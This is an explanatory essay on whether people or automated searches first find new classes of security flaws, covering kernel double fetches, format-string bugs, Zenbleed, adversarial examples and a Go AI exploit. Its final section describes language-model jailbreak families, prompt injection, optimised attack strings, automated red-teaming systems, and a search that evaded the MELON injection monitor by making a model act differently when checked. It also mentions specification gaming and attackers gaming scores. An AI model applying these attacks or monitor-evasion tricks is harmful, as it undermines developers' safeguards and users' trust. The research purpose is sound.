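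Microsoft's security team was already looking for variants near each reported flaw, Serna wrote in *MS08-066 catching and fixing a ProbeForRead ProbeForWrite bypass* (2008). For the flaw fixed in MS08-066, a different one in the Windows kernel, the team combined fuzzing, automated analysis of the compiled code and manual source review. But a double fetch can occur anywhere the kernel reads a program's memory, so a search near one flaw could easily miss most of them.

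Mateusz Jurczyk and Gynvael Coldwind, two Google engineers, searched much more widely in 2013. An ordinary fuzzer has little chance of exposing a double fetch, because another thread must change the value in the brief gap between the two reads. Their tool, Bochspwn, could detect the two reads even if nothing changed the value and Windows carried on normally. It ran Windows inside Bochs, an emulator that imitates a processor in software, and logged the kernel's memory accesses. It then searched the log for suspicious patterns, such as two reads of the same address in a program's memory within a short time. People still had to work out which double reads were dangerous.

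Google Project Zero's *Bochspwn* found over 50 race conditions in the Windows kernel, according to the project's code page. Jurczyk and Coldwind (2013), in *Bochspwn*, say about 50 flaws were fixed in response to their reports and another 10 to 20 were fixed as variants. So at least 50 examples remained in one of the world's most widely used kernels five years after the class was named. The true number was higher, because the log covers only code that ran during the tests.

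These flaws had gone unnoticed mainly because the usual oracle couldn't detect them. Even after the class was named, two people had to turn its description into a pattern that a program could search for before the emulator found dozens of matches. The exact count depends on how the class is defined, since a double fetch is itself a kind of time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, an older class in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it.

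Bugs in a known class can also become easier to exploit over time. Forshaw (2021) of Project Zero described a trick for Windows 10 that detects when code accesses a chosen piece of memory and delays the access indefinitely. This can lengthen the time between the two reads in a double fetch, so a race that was too tight to exploit may become practical.

### Variant analysis, step by step

*Variant analysis* is the deliberate search for further instances of a reported flaw. Bochspwn did it by watching a running system. A code query, of the sort that GitHub's CodeQL runs, does it by examining the source code without running it. The tool first turns the program into a database that records, among other things, how values pass from one part of the code to another. For the flaw in the chat server's receipts, the search could then go like this:

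1. **State the cause.** "The server leaked a password" describes the damage. The cause is that a number from the message decides how much memory the server copies, and nothing compares that number with the text that arrived.
2. **Write it as a path.** The query has a *source*, where the number enters the program, and a *sink*, where the copy uses it as a length. It reports any path from source to sink that doesn't pass through the missing comparison.
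3. **Test it on the known flaw.** The query should report the original receipt code and stay silent on the repaired version. If it can't do both, it doesn't describe the flaw correctly.
4. **Loosen it.** The engineer replaces the receipt function with any function, and the one copying command with every command that copies memory. The query might now report 30 places.
5. **Read the results.** Perhaps ten are real flaws and 20 are false alarms, for instance because an earlier function already checks the length. The engineer teaches the query about that function and runs it again.
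6. **Run it elsewhere.** The same query can search other programs, and every later version of this one.

The query doesn't need to build an input or observe a failure, so it avoids two of the three ways a fuzzer can miss a flaw. It also covers code that no harness reaches, if that code is in the database. But it can find only code that matches its pattern. If one part of the server calculates a length from two numbers in the message, a query written for a single number may miss that code.

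Finding variants depends heavily on stating the cause correctly. Chrome's first patch for the V8 loop flaw checked whether the counter's starting value and its step could add up to "not a number". But a program can change the step inside the loop, so the attackers had to alter only a couple of lines to make their exploit work again. A query based on the patch would have missed the same case.

FreeType, a library that draws fonts, had a similar problem for six years. In 2014 Jurczyk reported that an oversized image inside a font could make the library set aside too little memory. The developers added a limit on the image's width and height, but they applied it after the code had cut both numbers down to 16 bits. An image with dimensions too large for 16 bits could therefore pass the check, and attackers exploited this in 2020. Stone points out that checking the original numbers would have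 prevented both flaws. Describing the first flaw as "the code relies on the image's stated size" would have been better, because it would have led someone to trace those numbers from where they entered the program.

Even a perfect search finds only the variants that exist when it runs. In April 2024, more than 15 years after Serna's post, a researcher known as gabe_k was examining a preview of Windows 11. *Exploiting the NT Kernel in 24H2* (gabe_k, 2024) reports that the new version had introduced two double fetches into old kernel code that had been safe.

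## Has an automated search ever found a new class before people did?

Several automated searches, starting with the first fuzzing study in 1989, have found a new class of failure before people did, if "found" means triggering the failure and flagging it with a rule that wasn't written for that class. But in each case a person had to work out what kind of failure it was, and after the 1989 study people took about ten years to see how dangerous the failure could be.

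### A noisy phone line and the C shell

One night in the late 1980s, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a dial-up line. Rain on the line added stray characters to the commands, which kept crashing programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) then tested this deliberately. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, they describe feeding streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 standard programs on several versions of Unix. On each version, between 24% and 33% of the programs they tried crashed or hung.

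The researchers checked only for crashes and hangs, not whether a program's output was correct. A script looked for the file that Unix saves when a program crashes, and the researchers watched for programs that had stopped responding.

One random string, `!o%8f`, crashed the C shell, which, like Bash, runs typed commands. An exclamation mark makes it repeat an earlier command, in this case the last one that began with `o%8f`. No such command existed, so the shell built the error message "o%8f: Event not found." and passed it to `printf`, the standard C function for printing text.

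But `printf` treats a percent sign as the start of an instruction. `%8f` means "take the next value and print it as a decimal number, eight characters wide". The shell had supplied no value, so `printf` used whatever was stored where the value should have been, and on a VAX computer the shell crashed. The researchers then wrote a second string by hand, `!o%888888888f`, which prints a number padded with spaces to a width of almost 889 million characters. Most versions of the shell hung while printing the spaces, which would have taken nearly 11 days on a terminal that shows 960 characters a second.

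Miller and colleagues understood that the shell's error routine caused the bug by treating any text it received as safe to print, and they recommended a simpler function that prints text without interpreting it. They filed the bug under "interaction effects" and called it perhaps one of their most interesting errors. In June 1989 Robert Cousins, a manager at the computer maker Data General, tried a similar string on almost every machine he could access, and all of them had the bug. In *A tiny bug in Csh which could be quite painful*, Cousins (1989) also blamed `printf` and encouraged readers to try other formats.

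Neither description of the bug mentions attackers, although the Wisconsin group did consider security. They pointed out that one of their other bugs came from the same programming practice that had let the Internet worm of 1988 into computers, and that further bugs might indicate future security holes.

The C shell's kind of bug was dangerous because of another `printf` instruction, `%n`, which writes to memory. It stores the number of characters printed so far at an address the program is supposed to supply. An attacker who controls the text can add instructions that step through memory until `printf` reaches a useful address, and then use `%n` to write there. The attacker can choose the number written by printing more or fewer characters, and a large width prints more. The input that hung the shell in 1989 used an enormous width, so it already contained one part of a working attack.

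*FormatGuard*, by Cowan, Barringer and colleagues, credits the first known discovery of these "format bugs" to Tymm Twillman, who was auditing the source code of the file server ProFTPD in September 1999. Few people noticed until June 2000, when someone published an attack on another file server, wu-ftpd, that gave the attacker full control of the machine. *FormatGuard* dates the discovery of "a major new class of vulnerabilities" to that month. A columnist in ;login:'s *Musings* (2000) was at first perplexed that some people said the wu-ftpd flaw was not a buffer overflow.

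After that, experts found examples first and tools then found more, as usual. *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities with Type Qualifiers* (Shankar, Talwar and colleagues, 2001) reports that within about a year experts had identified format bugs in dozens of widely used systems. It also describes a tool that searches source code for these bugs, which found several that the researchers hadn't known about. Cowan and colleagues' defence compares the number of instructions in the text with the number of values the program supplied. It stopped six of the eight real attacks they tried. One of the two it missed was the attack on wu-ftpd, which had its own version of `printf`. Compilers can now warn programmers about the mistake, and the class is a much smaller problem than it was in 2000.

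The fuzzer triggered the failure ten years before Twillman's audit and reported it under a rule that covered any crash or hang. The 1989 description was also good enough for finding variants, since a programmer could have searched for every place where outside text becomes the first argument of `printf`. But nobody had asked what an attacker could do with the bug, and the fuzzer's rule didn't test for that.

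An even earlier test had less effect. Douglas McIlroy, an early Unix developer, recalls in a message quoted by McVoy (2022) that Unix co-creator Dennis Ritchie once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in a standard directory. Many crashed because the line was longer than the space they had set aside for it. McIlroy writes that nobody was surprised, and "nobody was moved to fix the offenders".

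### A processor compared with itself

An explanation of Zenbleed, the flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors, followed much more quickly. Manufacturers already fuzz their own chips extensively, and Ormandy suggests that two unusual choices explain why they had missed it.

The first was how to guide the search. Finished chips don't provide code coverage, but they do have performance counters, which record internal events to help programmers tune their software. Ormandy fed these counts to the fuzzer, which could then favour instruction sequences that caused unusual events. This way, it came across the merge optimisation, a feature needed to trigger Zenbleed, without anyone pointing it there.

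The second was the oracle. Crashing may be the correct result for a random program, so a crash alone doesn't show that the chip is faulty. An existing method called Reversi follows each instruction with its inverse and checks that the chip returns to its starting state, but this is complicated on x86 processors. Another method compares the chip with a different chip or a simulator. Ormandy compared the chip with itself, using a fuzzer that generated a random program and a copy with barriers between the instructions to limit how far the processor could work ahead. The two versions may run at very different speeds, but they should produce the same result. If they don't, the processor has probably made a mistake while working ahead.

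Zenbleed first appeared as a mismatch of this kind. The processor keeps a table of where it has stored each register's contents. To zero the upper half of a large register, it sets a flag in the table instead of writing zeros, and releases the storage for other uses. If it did this because of a wrong prediction, it has to undo it, and Zen 2 could do so by just clearing the flag. By then, the storage might hold another program's data, which the register would show.

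Standard functions that copy, compare and measure text use these registers constantly. An attacker could therefore read passwords and encryption keys, even from another virtual machine on the same core, at about 30 kb per core per second. Ormandy credits two colleagues with helping to find the bug and a third with helping to analyse it. AMD received the report in May 2023 and released a microcode update for the chip.

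Zenbleed meets the requirement for a general oracle, since a rule that the two results must match doesn't refer to registers or to released storage. Whether the class was new is more debatable. A competent person working from descriptions of use-after-free would have looked at how software manages memory, and one working from descriptions of Spectre would have looked for traces in the cache. Neither description would have led them to the register file, which is where Zenbleed's stolen data ends up and where an ordinary instruction can read it. One could still define the class as "stale data from a shared part of the chip", which would group Zenbleed with the leaks from internal buffers published in 2019. The narrower description seems better, because a tester could use it to decide what to try next.

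Other researchers have since reused the oracle in Fuzzilicon, the fuzzer that monitors a processor's microcode. It compares a program with a copy that has barriers. On an Intel chip, Lenzen and colleagues used it to rediscover µSpectre, a class of microcode leak that people had first found by hand. They also found two new flaws in which a change made by discarded work remains after the processor should have undone it. One of these can switch off the chip's microcode patches, including security patches. However, the fuzzer found both new flaws by filling in a template that people had written to force the processor down a wrong path. Intel told the researchers that its existing protections were sufficient.

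Revizor found two new kinds of speculation in the same year as Zenbleed. The search again used a general rule, and people worked out the mechanism afterwards.

### The picture that hardly changed

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that an image classifier could be made to give almost any answer by changing a picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. The paper named such pictures "adversarial examples".

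Their search works as follows. Call the original picture *x*, the network *f*, the wrong label *l* and the change to the picture *r*. The researchers looked for the smallest change that produces the wrong label:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

The changed picture must also be valid, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error in predicting *l*. The search calculates from the network itself which way to adjust each pixel to reduce that error.

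This worked on every network and picture they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich". The average change across 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

Random testing would probably never have found this failure. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimised changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

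Pictures optimised to fool one network sometimes fooled others too, which counts against the natural explanation that each network had learned random quirks from its training data. Pictures optimised against a network with 200 units in each layer fooled a network with 100 units about 20% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise never did. Pictures made for a network trained on one half of the data could also fool a network trained on the other half. *What are adversarial examples?*, a set of course notes, adds that much simpler methods, such as decision trees and linear models, can be fooled too.

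By the time of the paper, the search had an oracle written for exactly this class, so the published experiments can't count as a discovery by machine. The first example might count as one. According to the course notes, Szegedy was trying to turn a picture of one object into a picture of another, to see what the network would change. The picture was supposed to start looking like the new object, but it hardly changed even though the label did. If this account is right, the search was optimising for a label, nobody had set it to look for a flaw, and a person noticed that the result was absurd.

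How new the class was depends on the field it is compared with. Since at least 2004, researchers had been studying how spammers alter messages to get past learned filters. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues published attacks on malware detectors and digit classifiers, using the same general method of calculating from the network's mathematics which changes would fool it. So people already knew that an opponent could fool a learned classifier. They were surprised by how small the change could be, that one could be found for every picture tried, and that it often fooled other networks too. Someone who knew only the work on spam would have had little reason to test for an invisible change to a photograph, so it seems reasonable to count this as a new class.

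Many researchers have since tried to remove the flaw, without full success. The most reliable defence is to generate adversarial examples during training and train the network to classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried a version of this, which reduced one network's error rate on ordinary digits from about 1.6% to under 1.2%. Networks trained this way resist attacks better but still make far more mistakes on attacked pictures than on normal ones. Researchers later adapted the same kind of optimisation to attack language models with text.

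### A ring of stones

The best counterexample may come from the board game Go. By 2022 KataGo, an open-source program, was much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. This opponent learned from the results of many games against KataGo, which stayed fixed throughout. It could also use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

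The search's first successful opponent beat KataGo in a way that many Go players dismissed. It placed a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo, which was far ahead, passed, and the game ended. Under the computer scoring rules, the territory didn't count because the hopeless stones were still in it. Human players would have removed them and awarded KataGo the win. The oracle counted any win under these rules as a success, and the weakness the search found had more to do with the rules than with Go.

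The researchers therefore changed KataGo to stop it passing too early, and trained an opponent against it again. This time the opponent found a real blunder. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and the loss of so many stones decided the game. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

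Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick by studying the games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo-based program without computer help, the Financial Times reported in February 2023. This is unusually good evidence of recognition, because the description was clear enough for someone to produce new instances by hand. It also reverses the usual order, since a machine found the first instance and a person then made the variants.

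Some of the same researchers had already shown in 2019 that one could train an opponent to exploit a game-playing program without playing well, and they started the Go project expecting something similar. But they didn't know what KataGo's weakness would be, and the search's objective was only to win the game, with no mention of rings. Researchers still haven't settled why KataGo misjudges rings. One idea is that the network evaluates a group by passing information from each stone to its neighbours, and that this goes wrong when the chain of stones loops back to its start.

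Describing the class has not been enough to fix it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against an opponent newly trained to beat it.

| Defence | Games the new opponent won |
|---|---|
| Train KataGo on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Train KataGo against one new attacker after another | 81% |
| Use a different type of neural network | 78% |

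Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood the new ones. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again forms of the ring attack. KataGo's developers knew about this class of failure and had plenty of examples to train on, but the automated search still found more variants.

### Scores that were too good

Evolutionary search starts with random designs, keeps those that score best, alters them slightly and repeats. When the score comes from a computer simulation, the winning design sometimes exploits a mistake in the simulation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of this.

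In one story, Robert Feldt was trying to evolve a controller for the cables that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded gentle braking. Feldt expected a long search, but almost perfect controllers appeared at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number wrapped round to zero and the simulation recorded no strain. That force would have torn a real aircraft apart. In another story, programs competed at a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won by placing its mark extremely far away. Its opponents tried to expand their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

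In these cases the search reported a success and no oracle detected a failure, so a person had to suspect the result. Feldt found the overflow only because the results looked too good, and then corrected the simulation.

These are the weakest of the counterexamples. Numeric overflow and running out of memory were already known classes of software bug, so the evolved designs had found new instances of them. The gap between what a score rewards and what its author wants is a more interesting class, but it is at least as old as the story of King Midas. People who train AI systems by rewarding results now call it reward hacking or specification gaming. They can correct each simulation or score once they notice the problem, but they have no general fix for the class.

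### What the successful searches had in common

The rules behind these finds were all very broad, as the table shows.

| Search | What counted as a find | What people had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Random text, 1989 | any crash or hang | that `printf` was reading the text as instructions, and later that an attacker could use this |
| Altered pictures, 2013 | the label changes | that the picture should have changed too |
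| Evolved designs | a high score | that the score was wrong |
| Go opponent, 2022 | a win | that KataGo misjudges rings |
| Random processor programs, 2023 | two runs give different results | how released storage came back into use |

These rules describe outcomes that would be strange or valuable whatever caused them, so they can flag failures that the people who wrote the rules never imagined. *SoK*, a review of 52 hardware fuzzing tools (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), states that people must explicitly define in the oracle every class of failure they intend to find, and that "anything not checked remains invisible". The second claim is clearly right. For example, a fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss a leaked password. The first claim holds for Zenbleed only if "two runs differ" counts as a class of failure, and nobody could have known from that definition where to look.

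Few hardware fuzzers compare the target with itself or with another version in this way. Abarajithan and colleagues count 11 of the 52 that compare pairs of runs, states or designs. Another 21 check the hardware against a separate model of what it should do. Six have no rule for passing or failing, and two leave that to the user or an outside checker. *Phantom Trails* argues that current tools for finding processor leaks rely too much on templates of known flaws and risk overfitting to them. It proposes a more general detector.

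Broad rules also flag many things that don't matter. Abarajithan and colleagues stress that a report is only a potential failure, and that someone still has to reproduce it, shorten it, group it with its duplicates and find the cause. This work can take a lot of judgement. The first Go opponent, for example, was a complete success by the rule, but people then argued about whether it had exposed a flaw in KataGo or in the scoring.

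In all of the searches, each trial also took little time or effort. Testing a random string or a short program takes a fraction of a second, and a game of Go between two programs takes little effort compared with a game against an expert. The Go opponent needed a great deal of computing in total, but nobody had to be present for each game. This kind of search is much harder to run when each trial needs a person to judge it or can do real damage.

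These common features are plausible explanations, but there is little evidence for them. Thousands of fuzzing runs have used a broad oracle and trials that need little compute, yet found only familiar bugs. Without knowing how many such searches failed, we can't say how much a broad oracle improves the chance of finding a new class. The cases do suggest that a search whose oracle describes one known class is unlikely to find a different one, except by accident.

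### Who goes into the record

The famous examples are not a fair sample. People illustrate "people first, tools second" with Shellshock and Spectre because each has a clear story about a person who had an idea. The counterexamples here are famous too, and someone looking for machine discoveries would pick them for the same reason. Counting the examples on each side is therefore a poor way to estimate how often either order occurs.

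The record is harder to read because sources disagree about who discovered a class and when. They give at least three starting dates for format bugs. Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018) credits the Wisconsin researchers with discovering them. Cowan and colleagues (2001) credit Twillman, who found them by reading code in September 1999. *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, a 2001 guide, says they had been public since June 1999 and that people realised the danger in June 2000. A count based on either 2001 source would list the class as a human discovery, while one based on Trail of Bits could list it under fuzzing. Each date is defensible, depending on whether "discovery" means triggering the failure, explaining it or recognising the danger.

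Even when a tool triggers the first instance, the credit usually goes to whoever ran it. Ormandy writes both that he discovered Zenbleed and that fuzzing found it, and both are true. Trail of Bits likewise credits the researchers for format bugs, rather than their random text generator. Official identifiers can hide a tool's part completely. For instance, AMD filed TREVEX's variant of floating-point value injection under the 2021 entry for that leak, so anyone counting entries would miss the tool's contribution.

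Some machine discoveries never reach the record. Lehman and colleagues say researchers usually treated a strange evolved result as a nuisance, fixed the simulation and left the episode out of their papers, so the stories survived mainly by word of mouth. Many crashes also go unexplained. Miller and colleagues could not explain some of theirs, in several cases because they didn't have the source code. Hao and colleagues had no reproducer for about two thirds of their new kernel crashes. Most of these crashes were probably ordinary bugs, but a machine may already have triggered one from an undescribed class without anyone recognizing it.

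There is also bias in the other direction, toward automated tools. People who build a tool have good reason to publish what it finds and to call the finds new, while someone who spots a flaw by reading code may just fix it. Researchers also report a tool's successes more often than the months when it found nothing.

It isn't clear which of these biases is larger. The counterexamples, above all KataGo and Zenbleed, show that people don't always find a new class first, but whether they usually do is still open. For processor leaks, Weber and colleagues say that people found most of the known attacks by hand, but general tools have existed for only a few years, so people had a head start.

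## In language models, who found the kinds of attack and who multiplied them?

For language models, researchers and ordinary users described most of the main kinds of attack before automated tools produced them in bulk. This history is fairly easy to trace because anyone who can type can attack a chatbot, and many users post their successes online. Two cases fit this pattern less well: strings of near-gibberish that only a computer search could find, and an attack system that starts with no list of tactics and builds its own.

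### Where the main families came from

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a language model do something its developers tried to prevent, such as giving instructions for a crime. One of the oldest kinds is role-play, in which the user asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the "Do Anything Now" prompts of 2022, which the paper credits to a user called walkerspider.

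*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 user accounts. Most accounts posted a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. Users were therefore both finding attacks and producing variants without needing automated search.

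Small changes to prompts were often enough to get past safeguards. When Shen and colleagues tested the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time, which suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. The safeguard resembled the patches in Project Zero's reviews that blocked only the demonstration exploit.

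*Prompt injection* targets applications that give a model text from strangers, such as emails or web pages. The attacker writes instructions into that text, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which users work against the model's developer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. People were already overriding a model's instructions by hand around the time OpenAI released GPT-3.5. For example, when developers added a line that switched off web browsing, attackers typed one that switched it back on.

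*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker never communicates with the model directly. In one demonstration, text planted in a Wikipedia article held only the first stage of the attack, and a web search retrieved the second. In another, the instructions were in an image.

As with Shellshock, it is debatable whether this was a new class. Running untrusted input as instructions is an old mistake, and a security engineer in 2022 could have guessed that language models would be open to it. But the usual remedy is harder to apply, because Bash could distinguish functions from ordinary settings by a variable's name, whereas a language model receives its instructions and untrusted input as one stream of text. Some systems avoid this problem by making the model fix its plan before it reads anything from outside. Nasr and colleagues left those systems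 out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios, but they note that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

Researchers also found *many-shot jailbreaking*, which Anthropic published in April 2024. The attacker fills a very long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern, as Peng, Michael and colleagues explain in *Rapid Response* (2024). In other attacks that researchers described, the attacker writes the request in a cipher or builds up to it over several messages.

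The last family is *optimised strings*. A search program finds a sequence of words and symbols, often meaningless to a person, that makes the model comply when the attacker adds it to a request.

| Family | How it works | First found by |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | the model answers as a character without rules | users, 2022 |
| Direct prompt injection | typed text overrides earlier instructions | people, by hand |
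| Indirect prompt injection | a web page or email contains instructions for the model | researchers, 2023 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | a long list of examples sets a pattern of compliance | researchers, 2024 |
| Optimised strings | calculated text makes the model comply | searches that researchers designed for the purpose, 2019 and 2023 |

### What the automated methods started from

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, pioneered using one model to attack another. They had Gopher, a DeepMind language model, write questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, then judged whether each answer was offensive. Given a one-line request for a list of questions, Gopher wrote 500,000, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive answer.

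People chose the type of harm, the one-line request and the judge, which served as the oracle, but they did not specify what flaw in the chatbot would cause the harm. Like the 1989 rule that any crash or hang counts as a failure, this oracle could therefore flag failures with causes nobody had thought of. But it covered only one type of harm, so the researchers wrote a new request and a new rule to test for another, such as giving out real people's phone numbers. Finding a suitable request usually took a few minutes, so a harm was quick to encode once somebody had thought of it.

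The researchers hoped to prevent oversights like the one Microsoft admitted to in 2016, after users got its chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Their method can help only with harms the developer has already thought of, but it doesn't require the developer to think of the questions that cause them.

Rewarding the attacking model for success made it more effective but less varied. In the most aggressive version, over 40% of its questions drew an offensive answer, but 78% of all its questions contained the word "invisible". Most were variants of one question about what someone would do if they were invisible.

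*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took its tactics from real users. The researchers read about 200 jailbreak prompts from public chat logs and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through almost 17,000 such prompts, marking the tactics it had been given and describing any others. Software merged descriptions with similar meanings, leaving 5,688 groups of tactics, such as hiding a harmful request in a joke or opening with a disclaimer. Another model then combined several tactics at a time into new attacks.

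The 5,688 groups are not a count of failure classes, because the number depends on how similar two descriptions must be before the software merges them, and many of the tactics are matters of style or format. The division of labour is more informative. Users invented the tactics, researchers described the first 35, and GPT-4 described others well enough for another model to apply them. That last step is part of recognition, although GPT-4 worked from prompts that people had written and that had already worked on at least one model.

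Combining tactics mainly increased the variety of attacks. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming found a working attack for 80% of harmful requests, compared with 79% for PAIR, an earlier method in which a model keeps rewriting a prompt. The researchers also measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five different attacks within 30 tries. Averaged over those five targets, the success rate was 60% for WildTeaming and 45% for PAIR.

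*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) followed the same order within a single project. It studied how 92 people wrote jailbreaks and then built an automatic generator based on the findings.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, fixed the categories in advance as a grid of ten types of risk, such as fraud, and ten styles of attack, such as misspelling or appeals to authority. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt so far for one combination. In each round, the program takes a prompt from one cell and has a model rewrite it to fit another. The target answers the new prompt, and a judging model compares that answer with the one produced by the prompt already in the cell. If the new answer is more harmful, the new prompt replaces the old one.

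After 2,000 rounds against small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked. Writing each prompt from scratch, without reusing earlier ones, did worse. The search filled the grid well but could not add a column to it. It also filed each prompt under the style the rewriting model had been told to use. If a prompt written for the "misspellings" style succeeded through some unlisted trick, the program would still store it under "misspellings", and a person would have to notice the difference.

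### Strings that no person would write

People could hardly have found optimised strings by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for a string *s* that would make a model begin its answer to a harmful request *x* with a chosen agreeable opening *y*. They minimised

L(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

where *p* is the probability that the model produces that opening. A lower value means the model is more likely to start by agreeing, and a model that starts by agreeing tends to carry on. The search calculates from the model's internals which replacements in the string look promising, tests a sample of them and keeps the best.

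The attack got Vicuna, a small open model, to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Strings optimised on small open models also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers couldn't see. They succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2% on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers were surprised at how well the strings transferred.

Zou and colleagues call their method "a new class of adversarial attacks", but its main parts came from earlier work. The target of the search came from people writing jailbreaks by hand, who had already found that it helps to get the model to begin its reply agreeably. The search method extended an older one called AutoPrompt. Eric Wallace and colleagues had also published *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019). *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) explains that their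 triggers were sequences that push a model towards a specific prediction when added to any input. The idea goes back to the altered pictures of 2013.

Other researchers had already tried to find such strings for models trained to refuse harmful requests, with little success. That is good evidence that people had described the class before a tool could produce reliable examples of it. The 2023 search used an oracle written for this kind of failure. It produced instances that no person could have written and showed that an already known weakness extended to commercial chatbots.

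### A library that starts empty

AutoDAN-Turbo is harder to fit into the sequence because people gave it no tactics. An attacking model writes a prompt using any approach it can, the target answers, and a third model scores how harmful the answer is. If one prompt scores higher than another, a summarising model compares the two, names and defines the difference, and stores it with an example. The attacking model can then reuse or combine the stored strategies. People supplied the harmful requests and the scoring model. They also defined a strategy very broadly, as any added text that raises the score.

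The library grew to 73 or 56 strategies, depending on the attacking model. The best version succeeded on 88.5% of requests against a late-2023 version of GPT-4.

The descriptions were also reusable. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies by attacking the smallest Llama 2 model, then froze it. Attacks using the frozen library and the same attacking model succeeded 41% of the time against the much larger Llama 3 70B, while none of five earlier methods exceeded 25%. Writing descriptions that lead to further successes is at least part of recognizing a kind of attack.

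It is less clear that any of the strategies were new. One of the paper's examples combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from satisfied users. Rainbow Teaming already had appeals to authority as one of its fixed styles, and other researchers had tried 40 human persuasion techniques on language models. Although the library started empty, the attacking models had learned from huge amounts of text, which by then probably included plenty of discussion of jailbreaks.

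The library probably had gaps, too. When Liu and colleagues added seven human-designed tactics, the success rate against GPT-4 rose from 88.5% to 93.4%. Success rates alone can't show whether the system found a new class of attack, because an old tactic can raise the rate as much as a new one.

### What replaced these methods

The success rates from 2022 to 2024 are for models that are now long out of date. The attacks have changed as well. Nasr and colleagues found that searches like Zou's, which use a model's internals to calculate changes to the prompt, were still unreliable on language models. They recommended methods that work on ordinary text, such as training an attacking model with rewards, or running an evolutionary search that keeps the best prompts and has a language model rewrite them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) cites newer systems that attack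 over several turns of conversation, evolve strategies against agents that use the web, or optimise the attacking system itself.

Nasr and colleagues used methods of this kind to break 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags the outside text as containing instructions. The evolutionary search had no information about this defence at first, but it reached a 76% success rate with text that happened to cause the harmful action only in the real run. When the researchers gave it a description of MELON, it quickly found text that told the model to behave differently in the two runs, and the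 rate rose to 95%. Here, too, a description from people made the search more effective, although it described the defence rather than a flaw in it.

Automated attackers also found ways to score well without a real attack. Against a defence called StruQ, one learned that a model is likely to echo a string that is repeated many times. This trick raised the score but gave no evidence about the defence. As with Feldt's simulated aircraft landings, a person had to notice that the score was misleading, so the researchers checked all the attacks by hand.

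The evolutionary search's attempts included encodings, several languages, poems and fake system messages. Its goal was broad: it only had to make the model carry out the attacker's task. When Nasr and colleagues looked through the results, they did not notice "a completely new strategy". This is fairly direct evidence that a strong search with a broad goal can succeed by reusing known kinds of attack, but it is thin because they describe their check as a glance, not a systematic comparison.

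### Comparing people with automation

Two studies from 2025 compared people with automated attackers and seem to reach opposite conclusions. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants and prizes of up to $8,000. People did better than the evolutionary search on the 29 scenarios used for both. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a training site run by their company, Dreadnode, and found that automation did better.

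| | Nasr and colleagues | Mulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people attacked | 29 scenarios, mostly models protected by recent defences | 30 set challenges |
| What counts as automation | one run of a search program per scenario, with up to 800 queries | users running scripts for some or all of their attempts |
| Success of people | 100% of scenarios for all participants together; 75% for the best individual | 47.6% of cases in which a user tried a challenge by hand |
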